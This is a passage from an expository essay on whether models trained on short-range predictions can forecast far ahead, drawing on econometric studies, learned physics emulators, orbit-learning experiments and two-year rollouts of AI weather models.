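After one step, a shock of size 1 shrinks to 0.999 if a is 0.999 and stays at 1 if a is exactly 1. This 0.1% difference grows because a rollout multiplies by a at every step. After 1,000 steps, about 37% of the shock is left in the first case (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and all of it in the second.

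The long-run statistics differ even more. With a = 0.999, the weak pull towards zero eventually balances the noise, and the quantity settles into a range with a standard deviation of about 22. With a = 1, nothing pulls it back, so its standard deviation reaches 100 after 10,000 steps and keeps growing. The quantity then has no long-run average or spread to predict. An error of 0.001 in a can therefore make a forecaster wrong about whether a normal range exists.

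Using the wrong rule barely changes one-step scores. When the quantity is 22 away from zero, which is typical for a = 0.999, the two rules' predictions for the next step differ by 0.022, so using the wrong one raises the mean squared error by about 0.05%. A short record is also not enough to determine which rule is right. The usual formula for the standard error of an estimate of a, √((1 − a²)/n), gives 0.0014 for 1,000 steps. This is larger than the 0.001 difference between the two rules, and the formula understates the error when a is so close to 1.

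### What one history of the economy can reveal

Economists have studied this problem for decades because pension systems and climate policies need forecasts about as long as the single history available for each economy. Gourieroux and Jasiak (2022), in *Long Run Risk in Stationary Structural Vector Autoregressive Models*, treat an economic series as the sum of a fast part and a slow part. Shocks to the fast part fade within a few steps. The slow part drifts under small shocks of its own, with only a weak tendency to return to its average.

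Both the slow and the fast part can be estimated from a single record. Averaging the record over short blocks of time cancels most of the fast part and shows where the slow part was during each block. The variation left within each block is enough to estimate how the fast part behaves, and the roughness of the slow part's path gives the size of its shocks. With enough data, all these estimates approach the true values.

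The strength of the pull is the exception. Like *a* in the persistence example, it determines how much of today's deviation will remain in fifty years. Gourieroux and Jasiak cite an "impossibility theorem" showing that estimates of the pull's strength never settle on the true value, even if someone observes the slow part exactly and at ever finer intervals.

Unfortunately, long-range forecasts are the ones that require the missing number. In the model, a short-range forecast depends on the fast part's behaviour and the slow part's current level, both of which can be estimated. When the horizon is about as long as the record, the fast part's present state no longer matters, and the forecast depends on how the slow part moves.

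Gourieroux and Jasiak's impossibility result depends on the assumption that the slow part's time scale grows in proportion to the length of the record, so even an infinitely long record covers only a limited number of its swings. If the time scale were instead fixed at a century, ten thousand years of data would be enough to estimate the process's pull quite well. The assumption seems fair when the record is about as long as the time scale of the process we want to predict.

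Their remedy is to work out which strengths of pull are compatible with the data and widen the forecast interval to cover them. They try it on 50-year forecasts of five US growth rates, using quarterly data from 1948 to 2019. The 95% intervals become 10% to 200% wider. The interval for consumption widens by about a fifth, while the interval for investment nearly triples.

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, illustrate how little of a record bears on a long-range forecast. If an economist has 60 years of data and wants to predict average growth over the next 30, the uncertainty of the forecast depends essentially on fluctuations that take more than ten years to complete a cycle. This is true for data "of any sampling frequency". Müller and Watson summarise those slow fluctuations with 12 weighted averages of the data, so the forecast uses only those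 12 numbers and the overall average, whether the economist started with 240 quarterly figures or 20,000 daily ones.

Twelve numbers give little information about how persistent a series is. Müller and Watson find that the data on growth in American GDP per head are reasonably consistent with slight persistence, with none, or with a tendency for slow years to be followed by faster ones. Inflation appears much more persistent, and forecasts of it depend heavily on how that persistence is modeled. If the forecaster assumes that inflation returns quickly to a fixed average, the 90% interval for its average over 25 years runs from 1.4% to 5.7%. An interval designed to remain reliable under many kinds of persistence runs from −2.6% to 6.8%, more than twice as wide.

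Testing 25-year forecasts directly would take centuries, so Müller and Watson compare the two kinds of interval on shorter forecasts with the same ratio of forecast length to record length. They take one year of daily interest rates on three-month US Treasury bills, predict the average over the following half year, and repeat this through the data from 1954 to 2014, which contain 115 separate half-years. Intervals that assumed a quick return to a fixed average should have contained the outcome 90% of the time, but did so only 24% of the time. The more cautious intervals contained it 85% of the time. For stock returns, which have little persistence, the quick-return assumption did no harm, and its intervals contained the outcome 88% of the time.

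This test is persuasive evidence that assuming too little persistence is dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the cautious intervals will work for inflation over 25 years, because that conclusion assumes that inflation behaves over decades as interest rates do over months.

Müller and Watson conclude that informative statements about the very long run remain possible. Their cautious 67% interval for average growth in GDP per head over 75 years is 0.5% to 2.4% a year, which excludes many possible rates. But small differences in growth rates compound, so by the end of the period the interval runs from about one and a half times the starting GDP per head to about six times.

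### Rollouts against direct forecasts

Economists have thoroughly compared rollouts, which they call *iterated* forecasts, with direct forecasts.

In theory, either the iterated or the direct method can be more accurate. The iterated method estimates a one-step model precisely because the data contain many one-step examples, but if that model has the wrong form, applying it repeatedly compounds the error. A direct forecast is less sensitive to this error, but its estimates are noisier because it has far fewer separate examples to learn from. Many theorists favoured direct forecasts because they thought simple models of the economy were surely wrong.

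Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested this on 170 monthly American series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, interest rates and prices. Their models were autoregressions, which predict a series from a weighted sum of its own recent values. Some used the last four months, some the last twelve, and others a number of months chosen by a statistical criterion. The forecasts were backtests at horizons of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, starting in 1979 for most series.

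Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate than direct ones, and their advantage grew with the horizon. At 24 months, the direct forecasts had mean squared errors 5% to 10% higher on average, depending on how many past months the models used. An iterated forecast ranked first among the eight combinations of method and model for 70% of the series at three months and 81% at 24 months.

This makes sense because long-range examples are scarce. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann also find, through theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, that iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, whereas direct forecasts may do better when the model misdescribes how the series evolves.

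The exceptions were prices, wages and money. For these 35 series, direct forecasts from models using the last four months of data had mean squared errors 13% lower, on average, than iterated forecasts at the 12-month horizon. The advantage disappeared when the models used the last twelve months of data instead.

A slow variable is a plausible explanation. Monthly inflation behaves roughly like a slowly moving average with a lot of noise on top. Four months of data are too few to estimate that average well, so the rollouts of a one-step model given only those months are inaccurate. Twelve months give a better estimate, so giving the one-step model the longer history removed most of the error that direct forecasting would have removed, without direct forecasting's noisier estimates.

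These results cover horizons of at most two years, and most of the series had at least twenty years of history, so they don't support rollouts in general. When the horizon exceeds the record, as with the ten-year forecast from one year of data, there isn't a single example from which to fit a direct forecast. The rollout is then the only one of the two methods available, but it can still be very inaccurate.

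### When many short examples are enough

Combining many short records can make long-range forecasts much more precise. So far each forecaster has had one record of one process, and Gourieroux and Jasiak state their limit for a single time series. Suppose instead that 1,000 separate quantities share the same drift and someone watches each of them for one year. The standard error of the drift falls from 0.052 to 0.0017, and the standard deviation of a ten-year forecast falls from 200 to 61, hardly more than the 60 that noise alone would produce.

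Suppose a forester wants to know how an oak will grow over the next 150 years. She can measure thousands of oaks of every size for five years each, learn how fast a tree of a given size grows, and chain the results together. This works because the trees differ enormously in size, even though each one hardly grows in five years.

Those differences make slow decay much easier to detect. In the persistence example, a quantity that starts at 1 and decays by a factor of 0.999 loses only 0.001 in one step, which is too small to see against noise of 1. If it starts at 1,000, it loses 1. A hundred one-step examples starting from 1,000 would determine the decay factor to within 0.0001, easily enough to distinguish 0.999 from 1. So a model can learn long-range behaviour from short-range data, provided that several assumptions hold.

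The model's input has to include the slow variable, or at least enough of the past to infer it. A young oak on good soil can be as tall as an old one on poor soil. A model given only height will learn their average growth and apply it to both for the next 150 years.

The slow variable must also vary widely across the examples. A thousand five-year records of 20-year-old oaks won't show how growth slows in old age. The deep ocean is a harder case, because there is only one and it takes centuries to adjust.

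The examples also need to be reasonably independent. If a tenth of the daily noise variance is common to all 1,000 quantities, the standard deviation of the ten-year forecast is 86 instead of 61, and adding more quantities hardly reduces it.

Most importantly, the same law has to hold throughout. The hundred examples that start from 1,000 help predict a quantity near 20 only if the pull is the same fraction of the distance in both places. The forester assumes that today's young oaks will eventually grow the way old oaks do now, but a change in climate could make that assumption false.

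The American economy went through a large change of this kind when it became much steadier after the Second World War. Müller and Watson imagine using data from 1901 to 1946 to predict average growth in GDP per head from 1947 to 1992. The 67% interval is 0.1% to 3.7% a year, which contains the actual figure of 2.1%. An interval based on post-war variability would have been only 1.3% to 2.4%, so the one based on the earlier data was too wide. Had the economy become more volatile instead, the same method would have produced an interval that was too narrow.

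A short record can be enough, even without many examples, if the forecaster already knows the law. In 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi followed the newly discovered Ceres for about six weeks, less than 3% of its orbit, before losing it in the glare of the Sun. Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out the orbit from those observations, and astronomers found Ceres again at the end of the year close to where he had predicted. Gauss knew the law of gravitation, so he had only a few numbers to determine, and Piazzi's measurements were precise enough to determine them.

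Müller and Watson acknowledge that in some tightly specified models, a few parameters govern both fast and slow fluctuations, so the fast ones are informative about the slow ones. They don't rely on this for the economy, because the assumption is generally untrue and can lead to wrong conclusions about the long run.

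## Experiments in simulated physics

Simulations are the easiest place to test whether these problems ruin a real model, because the correct answer is as easy to look up at step 10,000 as at step 1. Researchers can train a model on short stretches, run it far beyond them and score every step. They can also restart from hundreds of different states, which eases the shortage of separate outcomes.

### Next-step training at long range

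Csala, De Pascuale and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive long-horizon prediction of plasma edge dynamics*, built an emulator of the plasma edge in KSTAR, a Korean fusion device. The physics code it imitates can take weeks to simulate one case. For each simulated millisecond, the code produces a snapshot of the density, temperature and radiated power on a 38 by 98 grid. The emulator predicts the next snapshot from the last three and the rate at which operators puff gas into the machine.

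The team trained four versions of the same network. One learned only from single steps, and the others practised on rollouts of up to 10, 50 or 100 steps. All four learned from the same two simulated runs. The test was a third run, whose gas schedule departs from the training runs after about 2.5 seconds. From that point on, the average errors, as a percentage of the size of the true values, were:

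| Steps rolled out | Trained on 1 step | Up to 10 | Up to 50 | Up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 6.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 8.1% | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| 2,000 | 21.7% | 15.4% | 13.2% | 10.0% |
| 4,000 | 37.6% | 30.5% | 25.0% | 20.3% |

The version trained on single steps is about as accurate at 100 steps as the version trained on 100 steps, but at 4,000 steps it has nearly twice the error.

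The ranking was different on the runs used for training. Over 3,200 steps of the longer one, the 10-step version had an error of 5%, against about 10% for the 50-step and 100-step versions and 17% for the next-step version. A developer who chose by performance on familiar runs would have picked the 10-step version, whose error at 4,000 steps under the new gas schedule was half as large again as that of the 100-step version. (All the long test rollouts come from a single simulated run, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than the steady widening of the gap.)

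Even the 100-step version got the slow trends wrong. In rollouts of 1,000 steps it followed the fast oscillations well, but at a point near the plasma's outer edge it predicted a fall in density when the true density rose. One would expect this error with a slow variable. The model also predicted some negative densities, which are physically impossible.

*HERO* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison on nine simulated systems, including turbulent fluids and several kinds of wave. The training runs were 51 frames long, and the test rollouts were 200 frames long. The error measure divides the size of the error by the size of the true field, so a forecast of zero everywhere scores 1.

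On two-dimensional turbulence that gradually dies down, a standard network trained on single steps had an error of 0.045 after one step and 13.6 after 100. Training on the network's own outputs for five steps at a time lowered these errors to 0.035 and 6.3. The team's own method, HERO, lowered them to 0.033 and 4.1. Its error at step 100 was 35% lower than the next best method's, but still about four times the error from predicting zero everywhere. One likely reason is that the true flow at step 100 is weaker than anything in the 51-frame training runs.

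The models did better on other systems. On the Burgers equation, a simple model of how waves steepen into shocks, the error at step 100 was 0.54 with next-step training, 0.24 with training on the network's own outputs and 0.15 with HERO. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic system, the corresponding errors were 1.13, 0.97 and 0.64, and the error stayed below 0.1 for 44, 45 and 53 steps. Small gains are normal in a chaotic system, where predicting a fixed number of steps further requires multiplying the accuracy.

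The same experiments show that accuracy at the first step can be a poor guide to accuracy later. Zhang and colleagues tested two types of network, one that works with spatial frequencies and one based on attention, the mechanism behind language models. With next-step training, the attention-based network was more accurate at step 1 on three of the six systems in the main results, but less accurate on all three at step 100. The team also compared copies of one network saved at different stages of training. Some of the earlier copies were about as accurate as the final one over the first steps but much less accurate later.

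Experiments in simple mechanics show a similar pattern. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave four kinds of model ten steps of simulated motion and had them predict the next 90. On a rotating solid body, a model called MoSim, which learns how fast each quantity changes, had a mean squared error of about 0.0000001, while the next best had 0.001. But when the researchers lengthened the predictions on three tasks, MoSim's errors grew exponentially, while the other models' errors grew less. Li and colleagues attribute this to MoSim predicting each state from the previous one alone. However, these tasks are deterministic and fully observed, so the previous state contains everything needed, and missing information can't fully explain the difference. A model that uses a longer history may simply be better at averaging out its own mistakes. Also, an error that starts at a ten-millionth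 can grow exponentially for a long time before it is large enough to matter.

### What the remedies teach

A next-step model is trained only on true states as inputs, but in a rollout every input after the first contains the model's own errors. Developers have several ways to close this gap, and it matters whether a method teaches the model how the system behaves or only keeps the rollout close to states like those in the training data.

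The easiest remedy is to add random noise to the input and leave the target unchanged. If the true state is x and the next one is F(x), the model receives x + noise and must predict F(x). The real system would go from x + noise to F(x + noise), so the model learns to remove errors, which the real system doesn't do.

The harm from this noise depends on where it pushes the state. Suppose the states the system visits form a thin sheet within the space of all conceivable states. When noise pushes an input off the sheet, the nearby training examples all lie on the sheet, so the model learns to return there. When noise pushes an input along the sheet, it lands among other true states, each with its own next state. The model learns roughly the average of those next states, which is close to correct if the noise is small. Noise therefore slightly blurs the dynamics on the sheet and adds an artificial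 pull towards it from outside. This makes rollouts more stable, but doesn't teach the model how the system would really behave off the sheet.

Csala and colleagues may have seen this effect by accident. Radiated power is the noisiest of their three quantities in the physics code, and its long-run trends drifted less than those of density and temperature. They suggest that the noise may have helped, and propose adding some deliberately.

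Training on the model's own outputs replaces random noise with the model's actual errors. In the version they used, known as the *pushforward* trick, the program picks a rollout length, say 40. It runs the model for 39 steps without updating it, then trains it to predict the true state at step 40 from the imperfect state it has reached. The target is again where the real system went, which may differ from where the real system would go from the imperfect state. Over short rollouts, this trains the model to correct its mistakes. In a chaotic system, over rollouts much longer than the Lyapunov time, the task becomes impossible because the true state no longer has any useful relation to the model's. The prediction that minimises the squared error is then an average over all the states the system might be in, which for a turbulent fluid is a featureless blur.

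A full multi-step loss also uses later errors to adjust how the model handles the early steps. This can teach the model real dynamics, because a wrong drift that is invisible after one step may be obvious after 100. It also takes a lot of computation, since the computer has to trace each parameter's effect through every step, and it produces the uneven error surfaces that Aceituno and colleagues described.

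HERO trains on five-step rollouts and compares the model with an earlier copy of itself, which the program refreshes every 2,000 training updates. The program rolls out the earlier copy, the current model, and the current model from a slightly disturbed start, then picks the worst of the three rollouts. It penalizes the current model more on examples where the model doesn't beat that rollout by a set margin. When the researchers removed only this extra penalty, the turbulence error at step 100 rose from 4.1 back to 6.2, so the penalty accounts for the improvement. But Zhang and colleagues show mathematically that it only changes how much each training example counts. It adds no information about the physics, so it can't determine anything that the data don't.

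Testing a model under changed conditions is a good way to tell whether it has learned the real dynamics or is merely stable. The HERO team trained networks on Kolmogorov flow, in which a steady, wave-shaped force stirs a fluid, and then tested them with the viscosity lowered by a third. At step 200 the errors were 2.3 for next-step training, 1.9 for the pushforward trick and 1.2 for HERO. Both remedies improved on next-step training, but all three forecasts were less accurate than predicting zero everywhere.

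The plasma results are more encouraging. The 100-step version of the emulator did best under the new gas schedule. If long training rollouts had only kept it among familiar states, it should have done best on familiar runs instead. It had probably learned something real about how the plasma responds to gas over a tenth of a second, the length of its training rollouts. The wrong density trends over a full second suggest that what it learned didn't apply to much longer periods, and accuracy fell again when the team raised the gas rate above anything in the training runs.

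### Ten thousand frames of turbulence

A rollout's statistics can still be right after it has diverged from the true trajectory. *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (Yang and Xue, 2026) presents MeLISA, a generative model designed to get those statistics right. It draws one possible future at random instead of predicting the average of them all, which would be blurred. It learns from windows of six frames. In use, it takes two frames, produces the next four and repeats.

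Yang and Xue measured three statistics over whole test runs. The energy spectrum describes how the flow's energy divides between large and small swirls. Fluctuation energy is how strongly the flow at each point varies around its average there. The mixing rate is how fast the flow stops resembling its earlier state.

In 320-frame rollouts of Kolmogorov flow, the five versions of MeLISA had spectral errors between 0.34 and 0.45, compared with 1.15 and 1.42 for two standard networks. A third standard network couldn't complete the rollout. MeLISA's mixing rates were off by 7% to 13%, while those of the two standard networks were off by 17% and 34%. The three larger versions of MeLISA predicted fluctuation energy more accurately than the standard networks, but the two smallest were less accurate. In 625-frame rollouts of a slice through turbulent channel flow, MeLISA and the standard networks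 had about equally accurate spectra. The best version of MeLISA had a mixing rate 14% off, while the standard networks were off by about half.

These are real successes for a model trained on six frames at a time, since the 320-frame test is more than 50 times that length.

Yang and Xue then ran MeLISA for 9,998 frames of Kolmogorov flow. They report that every version remained stable to the last frame and gave plausible results, but they give no statistics for this run, and their reference simulations stop at frame 320. A plausible picture at frame 9,998 rules out an explosion or a blank field, but not a flow that has begun to repeat itself or one whose average energy has drifted by 20%. So the evidence that MeLISA gets the statistics right ends at 320 frames for one system and 625 for the other. The physics solver could have kept running to supply the missing comparison. The measured mixing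 rate comes from only the first 20 frames of the decay, so it gives little information about slow changes.

One term in MeLISA's training loss seems to teach dynamics. Within each window, it compares the model's change from the first frame to each of the five later frames with the true change. If the flow's statistics are constant over time, the average squared change over w frames equals 2(C(0) − C(w)), where C(w) measures how strongly states w frames apart vary together. If a model gets these changes right, its states must therefore lose their resemblance to earlier ones at about the right rate, at least over five frames. When Yang and Xue removed this term from one version, its rollouts gradually collapsed towards the average flow. The spectral error rose from 0.54 to 1.46, and the error in the mixing rate rose from 21% to 83%.

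### When short training beats long training

Longer training rollouts have mostly improved long-range predictions so far. *To See Far, Look Close* (Ma, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result, in which models trained on short horizons and rolled forward beat models trained directly on long ones.

Their clearest case uses hourly readings from an electricity transformer. A network called iTransformer takes 720 hours of data and predicts the next 720. When the researchers trained it to produce all 720 hours at once, its mean squared error was 0.553. When they trained it to produce only 96 hours and fed its predictions back in until it had covered 720, the error was 0.476, or 14% lower. The same change cut the error of another network, PatchTST, by 13%.

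Ma and colleagues attribute this to a conflict within training. They split the 720 hours into four segments and computed how each segment's errors would change the network's parameters. These changes had little in common and sometimes opposed each other, and the most distant segment influenced the result most. The network therefore predicted the near future less accurately. PatchTST's error over the first 96 hours was 0.479 when trained on all 720 hours and 0.405 when trained on those 96 alone.

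This result is compatible with the plasma experiments, because "training on a long horizon" means something different in each. All four plasma emulators make their long predictions by rollout, and the long-trained ones were trained on rollouts. In *To See Far, Look Close*, the long-trained model forecasts directly, without rollout. Marcellino and colleagues compared the same two methods on monthly economic data and also found that rollouts were usually more accurate.

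The short-trained models here also learn to predict a fairly long range, 96 hours per pass. They need only eight passes to cover 720 hours, so errors have far fewer chances to compound than over 4,000 plasma steps. Their input is also long enough that the last pass still receives 48 hours of real readings alongside 672 hours of predictions, whereas the plasma emulator runs entirely on its own output after three steps.

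The data also make a rollout less likely to diverge, because electricity use and road traffic follow daily and weekly cycles that a model can learn. On weather readings taken every ten minutes, where the cycles are weaker, the gains mostly shrank to a few percent or nothing. On those readings, the 96-step iTransformer rolled out to 720 steps had an error about 9% higher than the direct forecast.

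The researchers' method of comparison also makes the results look better than they are. For each horizon, they compare the direct forecast with the best of four training lengths, one of which is the direct forecast itself, so the reported gain can never be negative. Some of the gains come from models trained on longer horizons than the test. For example, a simple linear model improved by 9% at 96 hours because the version trained on 192 hours happened to do better. In the most extreme test, they extended the horizon until the data contained only one forecast to score. The results still support a narrower but useful conclusion that, for data with strong cycles, a rollout in large blocks can beat a direct forecast.

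*AROpt* (Li, Cheng and Gu, 2026) adds rollout training to this kind of model. Li, Cheng and Gu claim that models trained for short horizons can forecast more than 7.5 times further ahead. But their training loss also includes later blocks of the rollout, each with half the weight of the one before, and computing it requires the true values for every block included. "Short-horizon" here describes how much the model predicts in one pass, and the model is trained on outcomes further ahead than that.

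### Planetary orbits

Paul Christiano's hopeful example was a network that learns to predict the planets and, in doing so, discovers Newtonian mechanics. A planet on a circular orbit shows why good predictions don't settle whether it has. Let x(t) be either of the planet's two coordinates, measured from the Sun, and θ the angle it travels in one time step. Then

x(t+1) = 2cos(θ)·x(t) − x(t−1)

holds exactly, at every step, forever. A model that has learned this rule predicts the planet perfectly at any horizon, and the rule contains no force, no mass and no law of gravity. It contains one number, which describes how fast this particular planet goes round.

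If the planet is moved four times as far from the Sun, its year becomes eight times as long by Kepler's third law, but the rule still predicts the original period. The rule was exactly right about the original trajectory and its long-run statistics, but completely wrong about the response to changed conditions. Newton's law gets all three right because under it the planet's speed depends on its distance from the Sun and the Sun's mass.

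In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of rule a real network learns. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the simulated orbits of many solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems very accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had organised its predictions around Newton's law should learn this task easily, since the force determines how the orbit bends. But its force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula that described these predictions and got a nonsensical law, which differed between samples of solar systems.

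They conclude that the network had learned shortcuts that work for particular tasks instead of one general law. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't quite rule out that the network contained something like Newton's law. A little extra training shows what a network can readily reuse, and the network might have held the knowledge in a form that is hard to reuse. Either possibility is a problem for anyone relying on long-range predictions, because the network's accuracy on orbits gave no indication that it would get the force wrong.

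In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered the law of gravity from 30 years of position data for the real Solar System, covering the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their network learned the mass of each body and the force between each pair, and calculated each body's motion from the sum of the forces on it. After training the network, the researchers searched for a simple formula that matched its forces and found Newton's, in which the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

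The thirty-year record covers less than a fifth of Neptune's orbit, and records this short cause trouble in other cases. It was enough here because every pair of bodies obeys the same force law, and moons close to their planets and planets far from the Sun provide examples over a very wide range of distances.

The researchers also built in the assumptions that the laws of physics are the same everywhere and in every direction, that force equals mass times acceleration, and that any two bodies pull on each other equally, so the network only had to learn the force. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. A network can find the force law when most of mechanics is already built in, even though a generic network that learns to predict positions may not.

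The right law extends so well because it rules out slow drifts in the size of an orbit. Suppose a learned rule has a tiny bias that moves a planet outward by one millionth of its distance every day. Nobody would notice this in a test of daily predictions, but after a million days, or about 2,700 years, the planet is 2.7 times as far from the Sun. A force that always points at the Sun and depends only on distance can't produce such a drift, because it conserves energy and angular momentum. If the constant in Newton's law is slightly off, the predicted orbit is still closed, but its period is slightly wrong. The error in the planet's position then grows in proportion to time instead of exponentially. If the period is off by 0.1%, the prediction puts the planet on the wrong side of the Sun after 500 orbits, but the orbit keeps almost the right size and shape.

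Even Newton's law of gravity doesn't give accurate trajectories for all time. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that the inner Solar System is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about five million years. Nobody can predict where the Earth will be on its orbit in 200 million years, even though we know the law that governs its motion well.

### Models pretrained on many chaotic systems

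For most systems, nobody can build as much prior knowledge into a model as Lemos and colleagues did. Another approach is to train one model on many simulated systems and then, without further training, give it a short record of a new system.

Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines equations, to produce about 20,000 new chaotic systems from known ones. A model trained on these could forecast chaotic systems absent from its training. It could also forecast some systems that vary over space as well as time, like fluids, although it was trained only on systems described by a few numbers.

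In *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025) focus more on long-term behavior. Their model, DynaMix, receives a stretch of data from a new system and continues it. They check whether the continuation traces out the right shape in the space of states and has the right mix of frequencies. DynaMix did better on these tests than Chronos, a far larger general-purpose forecasting model. Models like Chronos often settled into a constant value or repeated a piece of the data they had received. Repetition can look accurate for a while, but it fails as a long-term forecast of a chaotic system because such a system never repeats itself exactly.

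These models learn long-range behavior from other systems, which can be simulated for any length of time. This can make up for a short record of a new system if that system resembles the ones in the collection and the record contains enough information to identify it. The second condition can be hard to meet. In the logistic map, for example, the chaotic run and the run that settles into a cycle differ by at most 0.04 over their first six values. If the measurement errors are larger than that, even a model that reproduces both systems perfectly can't identify which one produced those six values.

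## Weather models run for months and years

The atmosphere is chaotic and has only one history, but that history is unusually well recorded. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather from observations and uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between them. It gives temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at many heights above each point of a global grid. Most leading models use a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 25 km.

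A model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, often along with the state one step earlier, and predicts the change over the next 6 to 24 hours. Beucler and colleagues write this as

x̂(t+Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t−Δt), …),

where f is the part the network learns. Longer forecasts are rollouts of this step. The training years of Aurora, a model from Microsoft, run from 1979 to 2020 and contain about 61,000 six-hour steps, each covering the whole globe.

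These models are probably the largest real-world test of transfer. Researchers can run them for thousands of steps and compare the results with years the models never trained on and with physics-based models that meteorologists have improved for decades. But they don't test what a network can learn from observations alone because, as Beucler and colleagues point out, the training data and usually the starting conditions come partly from physics-based models.

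The best learned models match or beat physics-based ones up to about two weeks ahead. Beucler and colleagues call the range from two to six weeks a "predictability desert", where the starting state of the atmosphere no longer helps much and the ocean and other slow influences don't yet help reliably. In ChaosBench, a test for this range, models built for weather forecasting often did worse after about ten days than *climatology*, a forecast that gives the historical statistics for the date.

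### Nine models over two years

A model that can't predict the weather on a given day next year may still produce realistic weather for next year. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started nine models from the weather of 1 January 2021 and ran them for two years, or 2,920 six-hour steps.

They describe three kinds of failure. In a *blow-up*, the highest or lowest value somewhere on the globe starts to grow exponentially. In a *drift*, the predictions slowly wander away from realistic values. In a *loss of seasons*, the planet-wide patterns stop following the calendar, which the researchers count as a failure once the patterns have been far outside their usual range for 45 days. The table shows when blow-up and loss of seasons occurred, for up to nine variables per model:

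| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None in 730 days | None in 730 days |
| SFNO | None in 730 days | None in 730 days |
| DLESyM (two variables) | None in 730 days | None in 730 days |
| Pangu | None in 730 days | Days 181–525, on four variables |
| AIFS | Days 16, 41 and 416, on three variables | Days 377–599, on all nine |
| GraphCast | Days 274–470, on all nine | Days 107–600, on seven |
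| FuXi (seven variables) | Days 10–491, on six | Days 56–323, on all seven |
| GenCast | Days 71–91 on five variables, day 217 on one | Days 79–105, on all nine |
| FourCastNet (four variables) | Days 8–9, on all four | Days 60–64, on all four |

AIFS, the European weather centre's learned model, failed even though it was the only one of the nine whose training data included the start of the test period. Pangu remained stable, but it settled into a single unchanging global state with no seasons.

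The blow-up measure also misses some failures. It detected no blow-up in three of GenCast's variables (two wind speeds and humidity), but all three ended the run with thousands of times too much fine detail. The measure tests for 30 days of steady exponential growth, so it can miss a field that goes wrong in another way. Averages over large areas can hide failures too. GraphCast and AIFS sometimes blew up in one region while the planet-wide patterns still followed the seasons, so a chart of the global average would have looked normal.

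Aurora and SFNO did best, although both did poorly in some runs on humidity near the top of the modelled atmosphere. Stability can also depend on the starting state. Lehmann and colleagues cite earlier tests of NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, in which only 22 of 37 starting states led to stable 40-year runs.

### How stable models treat small errors

In GraphCast and AIFS, the trouble began at small scales and spread to larger ones. In the last 30 days before it blew up, GraphCast had about 80 times as much small-scale variation in temperature at mid-height as ERA5. At the end of its two-year run, Aurora had about a third as much as ERA5, so its maps were too smooth.

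Lehmann and colleagues added random noise to the starting weather, as large as each variable's normal variation, and compared the result with a run without the noise. In GraphCast, the difference between the two runs soon grew exponentially. In Aurora and SFNO, it levelled off, and both runs continued to produce realistic weather. When the researchers replaced the starting weather with a picture of a cat, Aurora was producing plausible weather maps within about 50 steps, or roughly 12 simulated days.

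Over the first ten days, the difference between the noisy and clean runs typically shrank and then grew. If real states form a thin sheet, as in the earlier account of training noise, a stable model returns the noisy weather to the sheet within a few days, but to a slightly different place. Chaos then makes the two runs diverge until they describe different weather. A model can therefore be very good at removing unrealistic patterns and still be unable to recover the right trajectory.

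A model can also damp small errors too much. Beucler and colleagues note that the butterfly effect, the real atmosphere's sensitivity to tiny differences, can be weak or absent in models trained on reanalyses. They attribute much of the smoothing to the training score, which favours a blurred average here just as it does for turbulent fluids. Blurring removes detail, but it also helps keep a rollout stable. Lehmann and colleagues find that most of the blur in the stable models appears in the first predictions, and the long rollout adds little.

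The noise tests make damping a convincing explanation for much of the difference between the models, but not for all of it. DLESyM stayed stable for two years even though it rapidly amplified the added noise. The researchers also trained smaller versions of Aurora, changing one design choice at a time, and none of the versions they report blew up. This showed that many features aren't necessary for stability, but not which one is responsible.

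### Choosing a model by its short-range score

The small Aurora models are also a test of whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues trained four of them, with steps of 6 or 24 hours and grids of 0.25 or 1.5 degrees, and ran each for four years. Both 24-hour models reproduced the seasonal cycle in surface air temperature for all four years. The 6-hour models stopped doing so after 381 days on the 0.25-degree grid and 244 days on the 1.5-degree grid. The 24-hour models take a quarter as many steps to cover the four years, so errors have fewer chances to compound.

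The researchers saved each model at several stages of training and measured its error after a single step and its error in the average seasonal cycle over four years. The single-step error fell steadily with training. The seasonal error generally fell too, but it fluctuated from one saved copy to the next, and the correlation between the two errors was only moderate. All four small models, with 113 million parameters each, eventually matched the seasonal accuracy of the full Aurora, which has 1.3 billion. Aurora's extra size improves forecasts for the coming days but apparently not the seasonal cycle.

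*Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (2026) compares two versions of a network trained to predict sea surface temperature one week ahead. One version was trained with an extra penalty meant to limit the temporary growth of errors. The two were equally accurate at one week, so those scores could not have shown which would do better over longer periods. From about three months onwards, the version without the penalty was less accurate because its seasons drifted out of step with the real ones. Over the full 376-week rollout, the version with the penalty was three times as accurate. This was a single rollout from one starting date, so the factor of three may not be typical.

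### What the date contributes

Aurora receives at most a few hours of weather at a time, yet its predictions follow the seasons for two years. This is mainly because it also receives the date at every step.

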